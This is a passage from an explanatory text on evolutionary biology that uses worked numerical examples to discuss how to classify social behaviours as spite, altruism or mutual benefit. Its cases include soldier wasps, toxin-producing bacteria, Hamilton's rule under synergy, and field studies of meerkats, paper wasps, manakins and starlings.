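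Patel and colleagues reject Krupp's scheme because classifying such acts by primary effects alone would make them spiteful. They instead use the total effect on the actor and on the primary recipients. This keeps the useful part of his division, the distinction between a toxin and a gift of iron. It also follows the lifetime rule, under which a helper that later inherits a territory isn't an altruist. It would be hard to justify counting the inheritance but not the places that a rival's death makes available.

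### Sterile soldiers in wasps

The soldiers of *Copidosoma* wasps are a leading candidate for spite because they can't have offspring later. A mother lays her eggs in a caterpillar, and each egg divides into many genetically identical embryos. A brood of *Copidosoma floridanum* can number 600 or more. A minority of the larvae become soldiers, which develop early and have enlarged jaws. They never moult, and they die when their siblings eat the rest of the caterpillar.

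The soldiers can also discriminate between larvae by relatedness. *Spiteful Soldiers and Sex Ratio Conflict in Polyembryonic Parasitoid Wasps* (Gardner, Hardy and colleagues, 2007) describes experiments by David Giron and Michael Strand on the membrane that surrounds each developing larva. Soldiers attacked less closely related larvae more often when the membrane was in place or the experimenters had transplanted it. When the experimenters removed it, attacks no longer depended on relatedness.

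The soldiers might defend the brood against other species, break up the caterpillar's tissues to release food, or serve as weapons in a conflict between brothers and sisters. A female is genetically identical to the other females of her clone but much less closely related to her brothers, so she does better if more of the food goes to females. When all males leave to mate elsewhere, Gardner and colleagues' equations give the best proportion of males as 20% for the daughters, 50% for the mother and 67% for the sons. When brothers and sisters all mate with each other, the conflict disappears, because a few males are enough for everyone.

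The two explanations predict different sex ratios among soldiers, with more males if soldiers mainly help the brood and more females if they mainly kill the other sex. In *Copidosoma floridanum* and related species, most or all of the soldiers are female, and they prefer to kill males. The males seem to hide in the caterpillar's fat, but they can still make up only 10% of the surviving brood. This is good evidence for the conflict explanation, although soldiers that develop later seem to do more to defend against other species.

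An example shows how such killing can spread. Suppose the brood is half male, the males mate elsewhere, and all the food that a death releases stays in the caterpillar. If a clonal sister is worth 1 to a female larva, a brother is worth 0.25 and the average member of the brood 0.625. A female larva that becomes a soldier and kills three brothers loses 0.75 for them and 1 for her own future reproduction. Her death and theirs release food for four other larvae, which are worth 4 × 0.625 = 2.5, so the net gain is 0.75. If she killed only one brother, the gain would equal the loss.

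If relatedness is measured against the average competitor, a brother's relatedness is −1. The deaths of three brothers then bring an indirect fitness benefit of 3 at a cost of 1, and the act is classed as spite. If relatedness is measured against the brothers instead, the average competitor's relatedness is 0.5. Providing food for four competitors then brings a benefit of 2 at the same cost, and the act is classed as altruism. Gardner and colleagues accept both versions and call the choice between them semantic.

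They still prefer "spite" for research on real animals. This label treats the bitten larva as the recipient and measures relatedness against the average competitor, which is easier to interpret than measuring it against the brothers. It also groups the soldiers' biting with other harmful behaviour, for which the predictions differ from those for helping. For instance, many conditions favour helping all one's neighbours indiscriminately, because neighbours tend to be relatives, but indiscriminate spite is extremely hard to explain.

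### Toxins in test tubes

Bacteria allow a more direct test, because an experimenter can control which cells meet and which compete. *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Inglis, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) starts with a model in which a toxin slows the growth of its producers slightly and that of sensitive cells much more. If each patch starts from one cell, the toxin never reaches a sensitive cell and only slows its producers. If each patch starts from two cells, some patches contain both types, and the toxin can be worth making.

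In the model, local competition matters most while producers are rare. If production lowers the fitness of producers by 1% and that of sensitive cells by 10%, and each patch has two founders, the approximate formula gives producers a 4% advantage under completely local competition and none under completely global competition when they are 10% of the whole population. When they are 50%, their advantage is about 2% either way.

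In their experiment, Inglis and colleagues used the strain PAO1, which makes the toxin pyocin S2, and the strain O:9, which is sensitive to it. Half of the bacteria were producers at the start. They divided each population among six tubes, starting each tube with a single strain for high relatedness and with both strains for intermediate relatedness. For global competition, they mixed the contents of all the tubes before growing the colonies to start the next round. For local competition, they took the same number of colonies from each tube, so a tube that grew more bacteria than the others did not contribute more to the next round.

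The toxin producers did better with intermediate relatedness than with high relatedness, and better with local competition than with global competition. Earlier work on siderophores in the same species, using a similar design, had found that those conditions select against indiscriminate help. Because the two strains also differ in other genes, the researchers tested a version of PAO1 that could no longer make the toxin, to check that the toxin was the main reason for PAO1's success.

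Evidence from outside this kind of experiment is more mixed. *Antagonistic interactions peak at intermediate genetic distance in clinical and laboratory strains* reports that *P. aeruginosa* strains inhibited each other most when they were moderately similar. But *Spatial structure maintains diversity of pyocin inhibition in household Pseudomonas aeruginosa* notes that studies of other environmental microbes have given contrasting results. It also gives a reason for the peak that doesn't depend on negative relatedness: close relatives are immune to each other's toxins, and distant strains compete less because they use different resources.

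Two studies of infections fit the theory. According to the review *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, they found that when the parasites made bacteriocins, fewer hosts died from mixed infections than from single-strain infections, as expected if the strains were killing each other. However, Inglis, Brown and Buckling (2012) point out in *Spite versus cheats* that conditions favouring bacteriocins can also favour cells that use their neighbours' siderophores without making any. A difference between mixed and single infections may therefore have more than one cause.

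### Ruling out a later benefit

Many supposed examples of spite, including some that Hamilton gave in 1970, have turned out to be doubtful because the actor might gain later. Male bowerbirds wreck each other's bowers, the structures they build to attract females, but a male with fewer successful rivals may get more matings. Just before turning into pupae, the larvae of some mosquitoes kill all the other larvae nearby without eating them. Hamilton suggested that this protects them from being eaten while they are helpless pupae.

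Foster and colleagues list more than a dozen other behaviours that biologists had called spiteful, including gulls that kill their neighbours' chicks without eating them and monkeys that harass mating couples. In nearly every case they or earlier critics could suggest a direct benefit, usually less competition. They didn't measure those benefits, so the examples are unproven, but some could still be spiteful. To rule out a benefit, an observer would have to follow a long-lived animal for all the years in which one might appear.

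Sterile animals avoid that problem, but the cost to them is harder to identify. A soldier larva loses no offspring by killing one more brother, because she was never going to have any. In West and colleagues' table, spite must reduce the actor's fitness, so the spiteful act has to be developing as a soldier, which is how Gardner and colleagues count it.

It is less certain that bacteriocins reduce the fitness of the cells that produce them. A cell that bursts to release its toxin can't benefit afterwards. But Inglis and colleagues were not sure that cells have to burst to release pyocin S2, the toxin in their experiment. If a producer can survive, it may get some of the food that its victims would have used, and in a small enough group that could make up for the fitness it lost by producing the toxin.

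Lehmann and colleagues raise a different doubt about both the wasps and the bacteria. Their model treats all carriers of a mutation that descend from one parent as a single actor. Harming other families always increases that actor's reproduction, so they classify both the soldiers and the bacteriocins as selfish. If the actor is instead a single larva or a single bursting cell, it loses all its future offspring, and the same killing is spite.

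## When an act has no single cost or benefit

The effects of separate acts often can't be added together, because the effect of an act depends on what others do. An animal that hunts large prey alone may only tire itself out, but the same effort beside another hunter may feed them both. The acts in the earlier examples each had a fixed cost and benefit, and Hamilton also assumed in his 1964 model that effects add up.

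Biologists call this synergy, and it can be positive or negative. Peña, Nöldeke and Lehmann (2019) distinguish two sources of it in *Relatedness and synergies of kind and scale in the evolution of helping*. In a synergy of kind, the benefit depends on whether the recipient performs the act too. Hunters may share a kill only with other hunters. Some bacteria, by contrast, burst to release molecules that help only the cells that haven't burst. In a synergy of scale, the benefit isn't proportional to the amount of help. Yeast cells release an enzyme that turns sugar into glucose, but each extra bit of glucose speeds up their growth less than the one before.

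### A partner that changes the sign

Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, study synergy in a model where organisms meet in pairs and each either helps or doesn't. Suppose that helping leaves the actor with 2 fewer offspring and the partner with 3 more, and that if both help, each has another 3. The table gives the change in the actor's lifetime number of offspring.

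| | Partner helps | Partner doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor helps** | 3 − 2 + 3 = 4 | −2 |
| **Actor doesn't help** | 3 | 0 |

If the partner doesn't help, helping lowers the actor's payoff from 0 to −2, a loss of 2. If the partner does help, helping raises the actor's payoff from 3 to 4, a gain of 1. The partner gains from the actor's help in both cases, by 3 if it doesn't help and by 6 if it does, so the same act is altruism in the first case and mutual benefit in the second.

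If a share q of partners help, the average effect on the actor is

−2(1 − q) + 1·q = 3q − 2,

which is zero when q is two thirds. If 60% of partners help, the actor loses 0.2 on average and the act is altruism. If 70% help, it gains 0.1 and the act is mutual benefit.

When pairs form at random, the same threshold applies to selection, so helping spreads if more than two thirds of the population help and dies out if fewer do. This is frequency-dependent selection, in which the success of a behaviour depends on how common it is. Relatedness lowers the threshold because helpers are then more likely than non-helpers to be paired with a helper. With a relatedness of 0.2, helping spreads once a third of the population help.

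Under negative synergy, helping is worse for the actor when the partner also helps. If helping always benefits the partner, but the actor gains 1 beside a non-helper and loses 2 beside a helper, then in random pairs helping spreads when it is rare and declines when it is common. Selection therefore brings the population to the point where one third help. At that point the average effect on the actor is zero, so helping falls on the border between mutual benefit and altruism.

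In larger groups, the same act can fall into three of Hamilton's four classes, depending on how common it is. Suppose animals live in threes, hunting costs 1, and a kill needs at least two hunters and is worth 6, which the hunters share equally. A lone hunter loses 1 and affects nobody else. A second hunter gains 2 and turns the first one's loss of 1 into a gain of 2. A third hunter gains 1 but takes 1 from each of the other two hunters' shares. Peña and colleagues weight each case by how often it occurs. If every animal hunts with the same probability, hunting is on average altruistic when that probability is below about 19%, mutually beneficial between 19% and 75%, and selfish above 75%.

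### Changing one act, or fitting a line

Even in a fully described population, there is more than one way to calculate the average. In the helping game with a relatedness of 0.2 and a population in which 80% help, 672 out of 1,000 pairs have two helpers, 256 have one and 72 have none. So 84% of helpers have a helping partner, compared with 64% of non-helpers.

The causal method changes one act and holds everything else fixed. If a randomly chosen non-helper starts to help, it has a 64% chance of having a helping partner and gaining 1, and a 36% chance of losing 2, so on average it loses 0.08. Okasha and Martens point out that the reverse change doesn't have an equal and opposite effect. A randomly chosen helper has an 84% chance of having a helping partner, so it would lose 0.52 on average if it stopped helping.

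The other method is regression, a statistical technique for fitting a simple equation to data. Here the equation is

fitness = baseline − c·(1 if the individual helps) + b·(1 if its partner helps).

The values of c and b minimize the total squared error across the whole population. In this population c is −0.10 and b is 5.1, so the actor appears to gain 0.10 by helping.

| Method | Effect on actor | Effect on partner | Label |
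|---|---|---|---|
| A non-helper starts to help | −0.08 | +4.92 | Altruism |
| A helper helps, compared with stopping | +0.52 | +5.52 | Mutual benefit |
| Regression | +0.10 | +5.10 | Mutual benefit |

The equation has no term for the bonus, so it gives the wrong value for every kind of pair. For example, it gives −1.24 for a helper whose partner does not help, when the true figure is −2. But the errors cancel out in a comparison of the average helper with the average non-helper. Putting the regression values into Hamilton's rule gives 0.2 × 5.1 + 0.10 = 1.12, which is exactly how many more offspring the average helper has (3.04 against 1.92). This is the general form of Hamilton's rule, and it gives the correct direction of selection for any kind of interaction.

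The causal figures don't always correctly predict whether helping will spread. If only 40% of the population help, a non-helper that starts to help loses 1.04 offspring on average and gives its partner 3.96. With a relatedness of 0.2, Hamilton's rule gives 0.2 × 3.96 − 1.04 = −0.25, which suggests that helping should decline. But the average helper has 0.16 more offspring than the average non-helper, so helping spreads.

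The two methods agree if there is no bonus or if pairs form at random. Otherwise they almost always differ, because regression weights the two kinds of partner differently. In the population with 80% helpers, 64% of non-helpers have helping partners, but regression gives the gain a non-helper would get from starting to help if 70% did.

Okasha and Martens found a partial way to give the regression figure a causal meaning, using an argument that R. A. Fisher made in 1941 about replacing one version of a gene with another. Suppose an experimenter chose a small group of non-helpers, 70% of whom had helping partners, and switched them all to helping. Their average gain would be 0.10, as in the regression. With 70%, the switch leaves Fisher's measure of how strongly like pairs with like unchanged. Relatedness also measures this, but keeping it constant would require 74% of the group to have helping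 partners, and the average gain would then be 0.22. Okasha and Martens could find no independent reason to prefer Fisher's measure, so they concluded that the argument is not conclusive.

### Hangers-on, jealous rivals and nurses

Regression can be even more misleading when animals choose their partners. In *Limitations of inclusive fitness* (2013), Allen, Nowak and Edward O. Wilson criticised inferring the nature of a behaviour from the signs of b and c. They imagined a "hanger-on" that seeks out successful individuals and attaches itself to them without affecting anyone's fitness.

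Suppose a population has 100 hangers-on with 2 offspring each, 100 strong individuals with 3 and 100 weak ones with 1. Each hanger-on pairs up with a strong individual, and the weak ones pair up with each other. Individuals whose partner is a hanger-on have 3 offspring, while those in pairs without a hanger-on have 1, so the regression gives a b of 2. The hangers-on themselves have 1 more offspring than the weak individuals, so c is −1. By these signs, attaching oneself to a successful partner counts as mutual benefit. But the strong individuals would have had 3 offspring anyway, and the hangers-on attach to them because they are successful.

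Allen and colleagues gave two more examples. A "jealous" individual attacks a successful one, at a cost to itself, but the victim still does better than most. A "nurse" helps an individual that is doing badly, but the patient still does worse than most. The table uses their figures for the jealous individual and the nurse, and assumes that everybody else has 1 offspring.

| Behaviour | Actual effect on actor and partner | Effect by regression | Actual label | Label by regression |
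|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanger-on | 0, 0 | +1, +2 | None | Mutual benefit |
| Jealous attack (victim falls from 5 to 4) | −1, −1 | −1, +3 | Spite | Altruism |
| Nursing (patient rises from 0 to 0.5) | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | Altruism | Spite |

The regression compares the victim's fitness with that of bystanders, when the right comparison is with the fitness the victim would have had without the attack. No amount of data of this kind would correct the mistake, because the data don't include that second value.

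Allen and colleagues also argued that the general rule predicts nothing, since anyone who has the data to calculate r, b and c already knows whether the gene became more common. The values also do not carry over to other conditions. They cite an experiment on bacteria that shared a means of resisting an antibiotic. The researchers who ran it concluded that measuring all three values in one population would not have let them predict the outcome in a population with a different structure.

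### What regression is for

Allen and colleagues were mainly attacking a claim in *The genetical theory of kin selection*, where Gardner, West and Wild had used the regression form to show that Hamilton's rule is fully general. Defenders of the rule have since accepted some of the criticism. Birch agrees that the general rule can't predict change and doesn't by itself explain what caused it, but he values it as a way to organise explanations. For instance, if a behaviour has become more common and c is positive, the explanation has to involve benefits to carriers of the same gene or something other than selection, such as chance.

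Birch also replies to the hanger-on example. Hangers-on never pair with each other, so relatedness is negative. In the population of 300 above, r is −0.5, and rb and c are both −1. Selection therefore neither favours nor opposes hanging on, which is correct, and any increase in the behaviour would need another cause. This is a good defence of the rule as an account of how the population changes, but it doesn't justify the label, since b still isn't a benefit that anybody received.

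Wild and West instead assume from the outset that the behaviour affects reproduction and use regression only to measure the average effect, so they don't treat a correlation as evidence of a cause. On this approach, a biologist has to find out separately whether hangers-on do anything for their partners, and the example is a misuse of the method. The remaining case is synergy, where the partners do affect each other but it isn't obvious how to divide the credit.

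The causal method overstates the total gain when both individuals help. In the helping game, two helpers have 4 extra offspring each, or 8 in total. If only one had helped, the pair would have had 1 extra offspring between them, so each act made a difference of 7. The two differences add up to 14, which is 6 more than the pair gained. Inclusive fitness assigns every gain to the individual that caused it, so here it would count the 6 bonus offspring that depend on both acts twice.

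Wild and West split the bonus equally, crediting half to the actor's own behaviour and half to the partner's. In a well-mixed population, each act then changes the actor's fitness by −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 and the partner's by 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, and the two acts together account for exactly 8. By these numbers, helping is altruism. The actor's −0.5 is also the average effect in a population where half of all partners help, and Wild and West use it to predict whether helping will be the more common behaviour in the long run under weak selection. It shouldn't be used to label what happens in a pair of helpers, where each is better off for having helped.

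The same question comes up in termites, where a queen can't reproduce without workers and their help achieves nothing without her. Critics of inclusive fitness had argued that if the workers get credit for all her offspring, the queen gets none, and the theory can't explain why any termite should become a queen. Wild and West answer by imagining that a queen and her only worker swap roles. If the queen has f offspring and the two have a relatedness of r, the swap changes the queen's inclusive fitness by −f + rf and the worker's by f − rf. Unless they are clones, the queen loses and the worker gains, so being queen is better.

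Some biologists openly accept that these defences rely on approximations. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, concede that other quantities, such as offspring number, predict genetic change accurately in a wider range of models. They still argue that biologists studying social behaviour could hardly do without inclusive fitness.

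### Which rule fits which interaction

The economist Matthijs van Veelen thinks that the argument over whether Hamilton's rule is general has been about the wrong thing. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, shows that the familiar rule is one of many, all equally general, and that each comes from fitting a different equation to fitness. He works through three of them:

- If a trait affects only its carrier, the equation needs one term, for the individual's own trait. Selection favours the trait if that effect is positive.
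- If the trait also affects a partner, and by the same amount whatever the partner does, the equation needs a second term, for the partner's trait. The result is the familiar rule, rb > c.
- If the effect depends on what the partner does, the equation needs a third term, for both having the trait. The result is a rule that the biologist David Queller proposed in 1985, with a separate benefit for the bonus.

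Queller's rule multiplies each benefit by its own measure of association, which is r for the ordinary benefit and r + (1 − r)p for the bonus, where p is the share of the population that helps. In the helping game, the second measure is the chance that a helper's partner also helps. With a relatedness of 0.2 and 80% helpers, the rule gives 0.2 × 3 + 0.84 × 3 = 3.12, which exceeds the cost of 2 by 1.12, the same margin as before.

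All three rules correctly predict the direction of selection in the helping game, even the one that leaves out partners. They differ in how their numbers change as helping becomes more common.

| Rule | Effects if 40% help | Effects if 80% help |
|---|---|---|
| Own trait only | Actor +0.16 | Actor +1.12 |
| Familiar rule | Actor −0.70, partner +4.30 | Actor +0.10, partner +5.10 |
| Queller's rule | Actor −2, partner +3, bonus +3 | Actor −2, partner +3, bonus +3 |

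Van Veelen takes changing numbers as a sign that the equation is too simple for the interaction. Biologists already accept this reasoning when they use Hamilton's rule for social behaviour. The rule for non-social traits would predict the direction of selection just as well, but its single number would combine the effect of an animal's behaviour on itself with the effect of its relatives' behaviour on it. When there is synergy, the familiar version of Hamilton's rule mixes up costs and bonuses in the same way. Including too many terms is much less harmful, because the unnecessary ones come out close to zero.

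Van Veelen therefore thinks biologists should find out how fitness depends on the behaviour of both parties and then use the rule that fits, instead of asking whether Hamilton's rule holds in nature, as Bourke did in a survey of field studies. Queller (2011), in *Expanded Social Fitness and Hamilton's Rule for Kin, Kith, and Kind*, had already argued for something similar, an expanded inclusive fitness in which kinship is only one of several important kinds of association. Allen (2025), one of the critics from 2013, welcomes van Veelen's paper in a commentary, *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, and writes that a framework for cooperation with effects that don't simply add together "is taking shape".

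Queller's rule has an advantage for classification because its numbers can be read directly as the effects of an act. The actor's fitness changes by −2 beside a non-helper and by −2 + 3 = +1 beside a helper. But a better-fitting equation doesn't solve the problem of the hanger-on. In that example, the simple equation already matches the averages of all three groups perfectly, yet its numbers are not effects of anything the hangers-on did.

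### A correct model with the wrong signs

Even a model that adds up all the effects correctly may not show which cell an act belongs in. Scott and Wild (2023) warn about this in *How to make an inclusive-fitness model*, a step-by-step guide for biologists. Their method produces an expression of the usual form, with one term for the effect on the actor and another for the effect on the recipient, multiplied by relatedness. But the "recipient" can be the average member of a group that includes the actor, in which case part of the apparent indirect benefit is direct.

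Suppose an act costs the actor 1 and produces a benefit of 3. If the whole benefit goes to a full sibling, the inclusive fitness effect is −1 + 0.5 × 3 = +0.5. If the actor instead shares the benefit equally with an unrelated partner, its average relatedness to the two recipients, itself and the partner, is also 0.5, so the effect is the same. Selection favours both acts equally, but the first is altruism and the second is mutual benefit, since the actor receives 1.5 of the benefit, which exceeds its cost of 1.

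A helpful act also increases competition later, and the actor may be among those it harms. Scott and Wild therefore advise anyone classifying a trait to look more closely at its net effect on each individual, including these secondary effects.

### Labels for an average and labels for a circumstance

An act with synergy can still be classified by its average effect in a stated population. The classification has to specify how common the behaviour is, how partners meet, and whose behaviour is being classified. In the population with 80% helpers and a relatedness of 0.2, a non-helper that started to help would lose a little fitness on average and so be an altruist, while the existing helpers gain from helping. A biologist classifying an existing behaviour should probably use the figure for the helpers, because they are the ones performing it.

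The alternative is to make the label conditional on the partner's behaviour, so that helping is altruism when the partner doesn't help and mutual benefit when it does. These labels stay correct however common helping becomes, and they are more informative if animals can tell their partners apart. An animal that helps only helpers gains 1 every time and is never an altruist, even if others in the same population help everyone and lose by it. But conditional labels become unwieldy in large groups, where the effect may differ for every possible number of helpers.

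A label based on average effects can also change as the behaviour spreads. If relatedness in the helping game is 0.4, selection favours helping even when it is very rare. At that stage only about 40% of helpers have a helping partner, so helpers lose 0.8 on average and helping is altruism. Once more than about 44% of the population help, over two thirds of helpers have a helping partner, so helpers gain on average and helping is mutual benefit. If relatedness later fell to zero, selection would still maintain helping as long as more than two thirds of the population helped.

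## Animal helpers that turned out to benefit themselves

Helping was altruistic in most of the field studies Bourke surveyed. Several other well-known helpers looked like altruists until biologists found that helping improved their own survival or gave them more offspring later. Such a gain doesn't by itself rule out altruism, because West and colleagues accept a direct benefit as an explanation for helping only if it outweighs the cost.

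Whether helping raises or lowers an animal's fitness depends on how many offspring it leaves over its life and how many it would have left if it hadn't helped. To count the offspring an animal leaves, field biologists mark animals, follow them for years and use DNA to match young to their parents. Ulrey and colleagues (2026), for example, took DNA from the eggshell membranes that wild turkey chicks leave behind, and identified 307 offspring from 34 nests. Nobody can observe how many offspring a helper would have left without helping, so biologists have to estimate this from animals that didn't help, or from experiments that change an animal's circumstances.

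### Meerkats on guard

While a group of meerkats forages, one animal often climbs to a raised spot and watches for predators. The guard can't eat while it watches, and the others get a warning. Biologists used to explain this mainly by kin selection or reciprocal altruism. Theorists then suggested that an animal with a full stomach might be safest on guard if no other animal was already guarding.

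Suppose an hour of foraging is worth 5 to a hungry meerkat and 1 to a full one. An hour on guard is worth 3 to the guard if nobody else is watching, and 0.5 if somebody is. A hungry meerkat therefore forages, while a full one goes on guard if the post is empty and leaves when it gets hungry. Another full animal then takes over. The meerkats take turns, although none is returning a favour.

In 1999 Tim Clutton-Brock and colleagues reported evidence from wild meerkats that guarding benefits the guard itself. Guards chose safe sites. The same animal seldom did two turns in a row, but the group had no regular rota. Meerkats guarded more, and went back on guard sooner, when the researchers fed them. *Guarding Behavior in Meerkats*, Short's teaching case based on the study, reports that solitary meerkats spent as much time on guard as meerkats in groups.

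The solitary meerkats are the best evidence that guarding benefits the guard, because they had nobody to warn. The feeding result is weaker evidence. Meerkats that have just eaten have less need to forage, so they would guard more even if guarding had evolved to protect relatives. If guarding served only the guard's own safety, one might also expect a meerkat in a group to guard less than a solitary one, since its companions do some of the watching. Guarding could therefore still bring some indirect benefit through relatives.

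The first interpretation left out the guard's own survival, and including it moves guarding from altruism to mutual benefit. In Hamilton's table a selfish act has to harm another individual, so these guards, which help their companions, are not selfish in his sense, although biologists often call them that. If meerkats would guard just as much without companions, the warning is a by-product, like the elephant's dung, and guarding is not cooperation either. The alarm call needs a separate label, because a guard that has seen a hawk could slip away without calling.

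*Sexually selected sentinels* (2016) suggests that guarding may also benefit males directly by helping them spot rivals that threaten their paternity or rank. In *Many-eyes and sentinels in selfish and cooperative groups*, Pilgrim, Bate and colleagues (2026) modelled when a group should have a dedicated lookout instead of every member glancing up now and then. Dedicated lookouts do best when the cost of watching rises steeply at first and then flattens out. A good vantage point has this effect because climbing to it takes effort but staying there adds little.

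### Paper wasps that inherit the nest

Leggett and colleagues use the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus* as an example of mutual benefit, since a subordinate female may inherit the nest where she helps. Females start nests in spring, either alone or in small groups. In a group, one dominant female lays almost all the eggs and the subordinates forage for her larvae. Females live for only one breeding season of about five months, so a subordinate can't put off breeding until the next year. Biologists therefore originally expected her to be helping a close relative.

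David Queller and colleagues (2000) found in *Unrelated helpers in a social insect* that many subordinate wasps were helping a dominant female they were not related to. Milius reported in *Why is that wasp helping?* that about a third of females nested with an unrelated female. The only significant advantage the subordinates seemed to get was a chance to reproduce later, particularly if the queen died. Even help from relatives was hard to explain, because one extra subordinate adds so little to a nest's output that a full sister of the dominant seemed likely to do better on her own.

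Leadbeater, Carruthers and colleagues (2011), in *Nest Inheritance Is the Missing Source of Direct Fitness*, measured what the chance of inheriting a nest was worth to subordinates. They marked 1,113 females on 228 nests in southern Spain and took a piece of each one's leg for DNA. New adults emerge from May to July, so a single count would have missed most of them. Instead, the researchers collected a different random set of nests at each of four points in the season and matched the pupae to their mothers. More than half of the nests failed before their collection date, and the subordinates on those nests were counted as having no offspring.

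The average subordinate still produced more young than the average lone female. Of the subordinates' young, 32% came from eggs laid while the dominant was alive and 68% from eggs laid after the subordinate took over the nest. Few subordinates took over, since the dominant kept her position all season on an estimated 87% of nests. But a successor got the nest and its workers at the best time of year. On a separate set of nests, the researchers painted young females as they reached adulthood. Of the painted females they saw founding nests the next spring, 90% came from the two summer periods, when the lone females in the main sample had produced no pupae.

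A subordinate therefore gives up very little by not nesting alone, and joining a nest is mutual benefit even if the dominant is a stranger. The same is true if the dominant is a sister or cousin, because related and unrelated subordinates didn't differ significantly in the number of daughters they produced. But Leadbeater and colleagues found that a related subordinate usually gained more through the dominant's young than through her own, so kinship still matters for most of these wasps.

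The comparison with lone females also classifies only joining, since a wasp could join a nest and then do no work until the dominant died. *Unrelated Helpers in a Primitively Eusocial Wasp* (2010) raised this problem and suggested that the wasps may be unable to recognise their relatives, in which case working could benefit them on average. The 2011 results fit that suggestion, since at least 12.8% of the unrelated subordinates had a sister who was the dominant on a nearby nest. *Biological markets in cooperative breeders* (2017) adds that a subordinate may have better alternatives than nesting alone, so earlier work may have overestimated her incentive to stay.

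The numbers below are invented, but they show how much the classification depends on what the subordinate would otherwise do. A subordinate that joins a nest and works has 0.5 offspring in every row, and the dominant gains from her work.

| What the subordinate could have done instead | Offspring if she had | Effect of joining and working | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested alone | 0.2 | +0.3 | Mutual benefit |
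| Joined the same nest and idled | 0.6 | −0.1 | Altruism |
| Joined a better group | 0.7 | −0.2 | Altruism |

Leadbeater and colleagues' data fill in only the first row.

### Manakins that dance for another male

Male lance-tailed manakins, small tropical birds, court in pairs. The two males sing duets and perform a coordinated dance, but the female almost always mates with the dominant male, the alpha. His partner, the beta, may spend several years helping him. DuVal (2007), in *Adaptive Advantages of Cooperative Courtship for Subordinate Male Lance-Tailed Manakins*, tested three explanations for the beta's help: he sometimes mates, he is helping a relative, or he benefits later.

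DuVal caught 457 birds on a Panamanian island between 1999 and 2004, took blood for DNA and watched their display areas for more than 4,000 hours. Alphas performed all 34 matings she saw. Of the 63 chicks she could assign to a male of known rank, alphas had fathered 61. Only 2 of the 52 betas had fathered a chick. The average relatedness between alpha and beta partners was −0.01, as expected if males paired at random, so the betas weren't helping relatives.

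The remaining possibility was that betas benefited later. From one year to the next, betas became alphas in 10 of 67 cases (15%), while other adult males did so in only 6 of 164 (4%). If the difference is due to helping, a year as a beta raises a male's chance of promotion by about 11 percentage points. If an alpha can expect 3 chicks during his time in the position, that adds about a third of a chick on average. Helping is then mutual benefit if a year of dancing reduces the beta's expected number of chicks by less than that. The reduction may well be small, since a male that isn't an alpha has hardly any chance of mating. But DuVal measured neither the reduction nor the males' lifetime number of chicks, so mutual benefit is likely but unproven.

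A beta may benefit by inheriting his partner's display area, but DuVal found that this happened in only 6 of the 13 cases where an alpha had gone by the next season. When she removed the alphas from eight display areas, seven of the eight betas began to behave like alphas within ten days. She saw four of the promoted betas again the following year, when one was still an alpha and three were betas again. DuVal suggested that betas may be apprentices who learn a difficult dance by performing it with an experienced male.

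The weak point is the comparison with other males, because a male that becomes a beta may already be stronger or more skilled than one that doesn't, and might have been promoted sooner even without helping. The removal experiment can't rule this out, because all eight males had already been betas. A better test would keep some males from becoming betas and follow them for years.

### Larger groups and returned favours

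A helper can also gain by making its group larger, which biologists call group augmentation. If animals in large groups survive better or find more food, a helper can benefit from raising another animal's young because they add to its group.

Suppose a bird's help adds half a surviving member to its group, on average. Each extra member raises everyone's chance of surviving the year by 2 percentage points, and the helper can expect 5 more offspring if it survives. Helping therefore gives the helper 0.5 × 0.02 × 5 = 0.05 extra offspring on average. If helping otherwise reduces its expected offspring by 0.02, the behaviour is mutual benefit. If the reduction is 0.1, the gain from group augmentation is too small to offset it, and the helper is an altruist. A group mate that doesn't help gets the same 0.05 without that loss, so by Wilson's comparison the helper is a weak altruist in both cases.

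Superb starlings in Kenya seem to benefit from group augmentation, because adults survive better and breed more successfully in larger groups. Earl, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, asked what else might explain their helping. Over 20 years and 40 breeding seasons, researchers recorded 563 helpers at 410 nests in nine groups.

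The starlings favoured relatives, giving 76% more help to a breeder with a relatedness of 0.19 than to an unrelated one. But more than half of the help from birds born in the group (55% for females, 62% for males) went to unrelated breeders. Group augmentation could explain why a bird helps unrelated group mates, but not why it keeps helping the same ones. When the researchers randomly shuffled the help to non-relatives within each group, it always varied less between pairs than in the real data.

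Some of those preferred partners returned the help. Starlings often switch between breeding and helping, and in 142 of the 528 pairs that could help each other, both birds did so at some point. After allowing for kinship, Earl and colleagues found that helpers gave 169% more help within these pairs than within others. Birds that had joined the group from elsewhere were mainly responsible for this pattern. Females born in the group never bred there, so nobody could return their help, and they favoured relatives.

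The study measured help in minutes rather than offspring, so it couldn't show whether the givers got back more than they lost. It was also observational, so it couldn't establish why the birds helped. A bird might help a partner because that partner had helped it, or two birds might help each other because both gain from the other being alive. Earl and colleagues recommend experiments to distinguish these explanations. They think direct benefits influence the starlings' helping more than indirect benefits do. That is plausible given how much help goes to non-relatives, but it is still a judgement about which benefits matter more.

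The time needed to collect this evidence is the most worrying result for other field studies. The preference for relatives was clear after 3 breeding seasons, but reciprocal help didn't show up until the researchers had data from at least 27. Ten years of data would have shown no sign of reciprocity. Short studies are therefore likely to overlook direct benefits and call too many helpers altruists.

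Few biologists can follow the same birds for that long, so some compare species instead. Sons and daughters are equally related to their parents' later chicks, so indirect benefits alone give neither sex more reason to help. Lund University describes a comparison of 20 bird species that used differences between the sexes to look for other benefits. The study concluded that helping also raises a bird's chance of inheriting the breeding group. Kingma (2017), in *Direct benefits explain interspecific variation in helping behaviour among cooperatively breeding birds*, also found that helpers' prospects of breeding in the same territory explained differences in how hard they worked.

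Kinship matters too, because helpers tend to work harder in species where they are more closely related to the brood. *Cooperative breeding beyond kinship* cites a study of one bird in which kin selection predicted helping but group augmentation didn't. *The Benefits of Help in Cooperative Birds* (Downing, Griffin and Cornwallis, 2020) reviewed 19 species and found inconsistent evidence that helpers increase breeders' success. Where they don't, helping at the nest may not belong in the left-hand column of Hamilton's table, which is for behaviours that benefit the recipient.

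### Turkeys that stayed altruists

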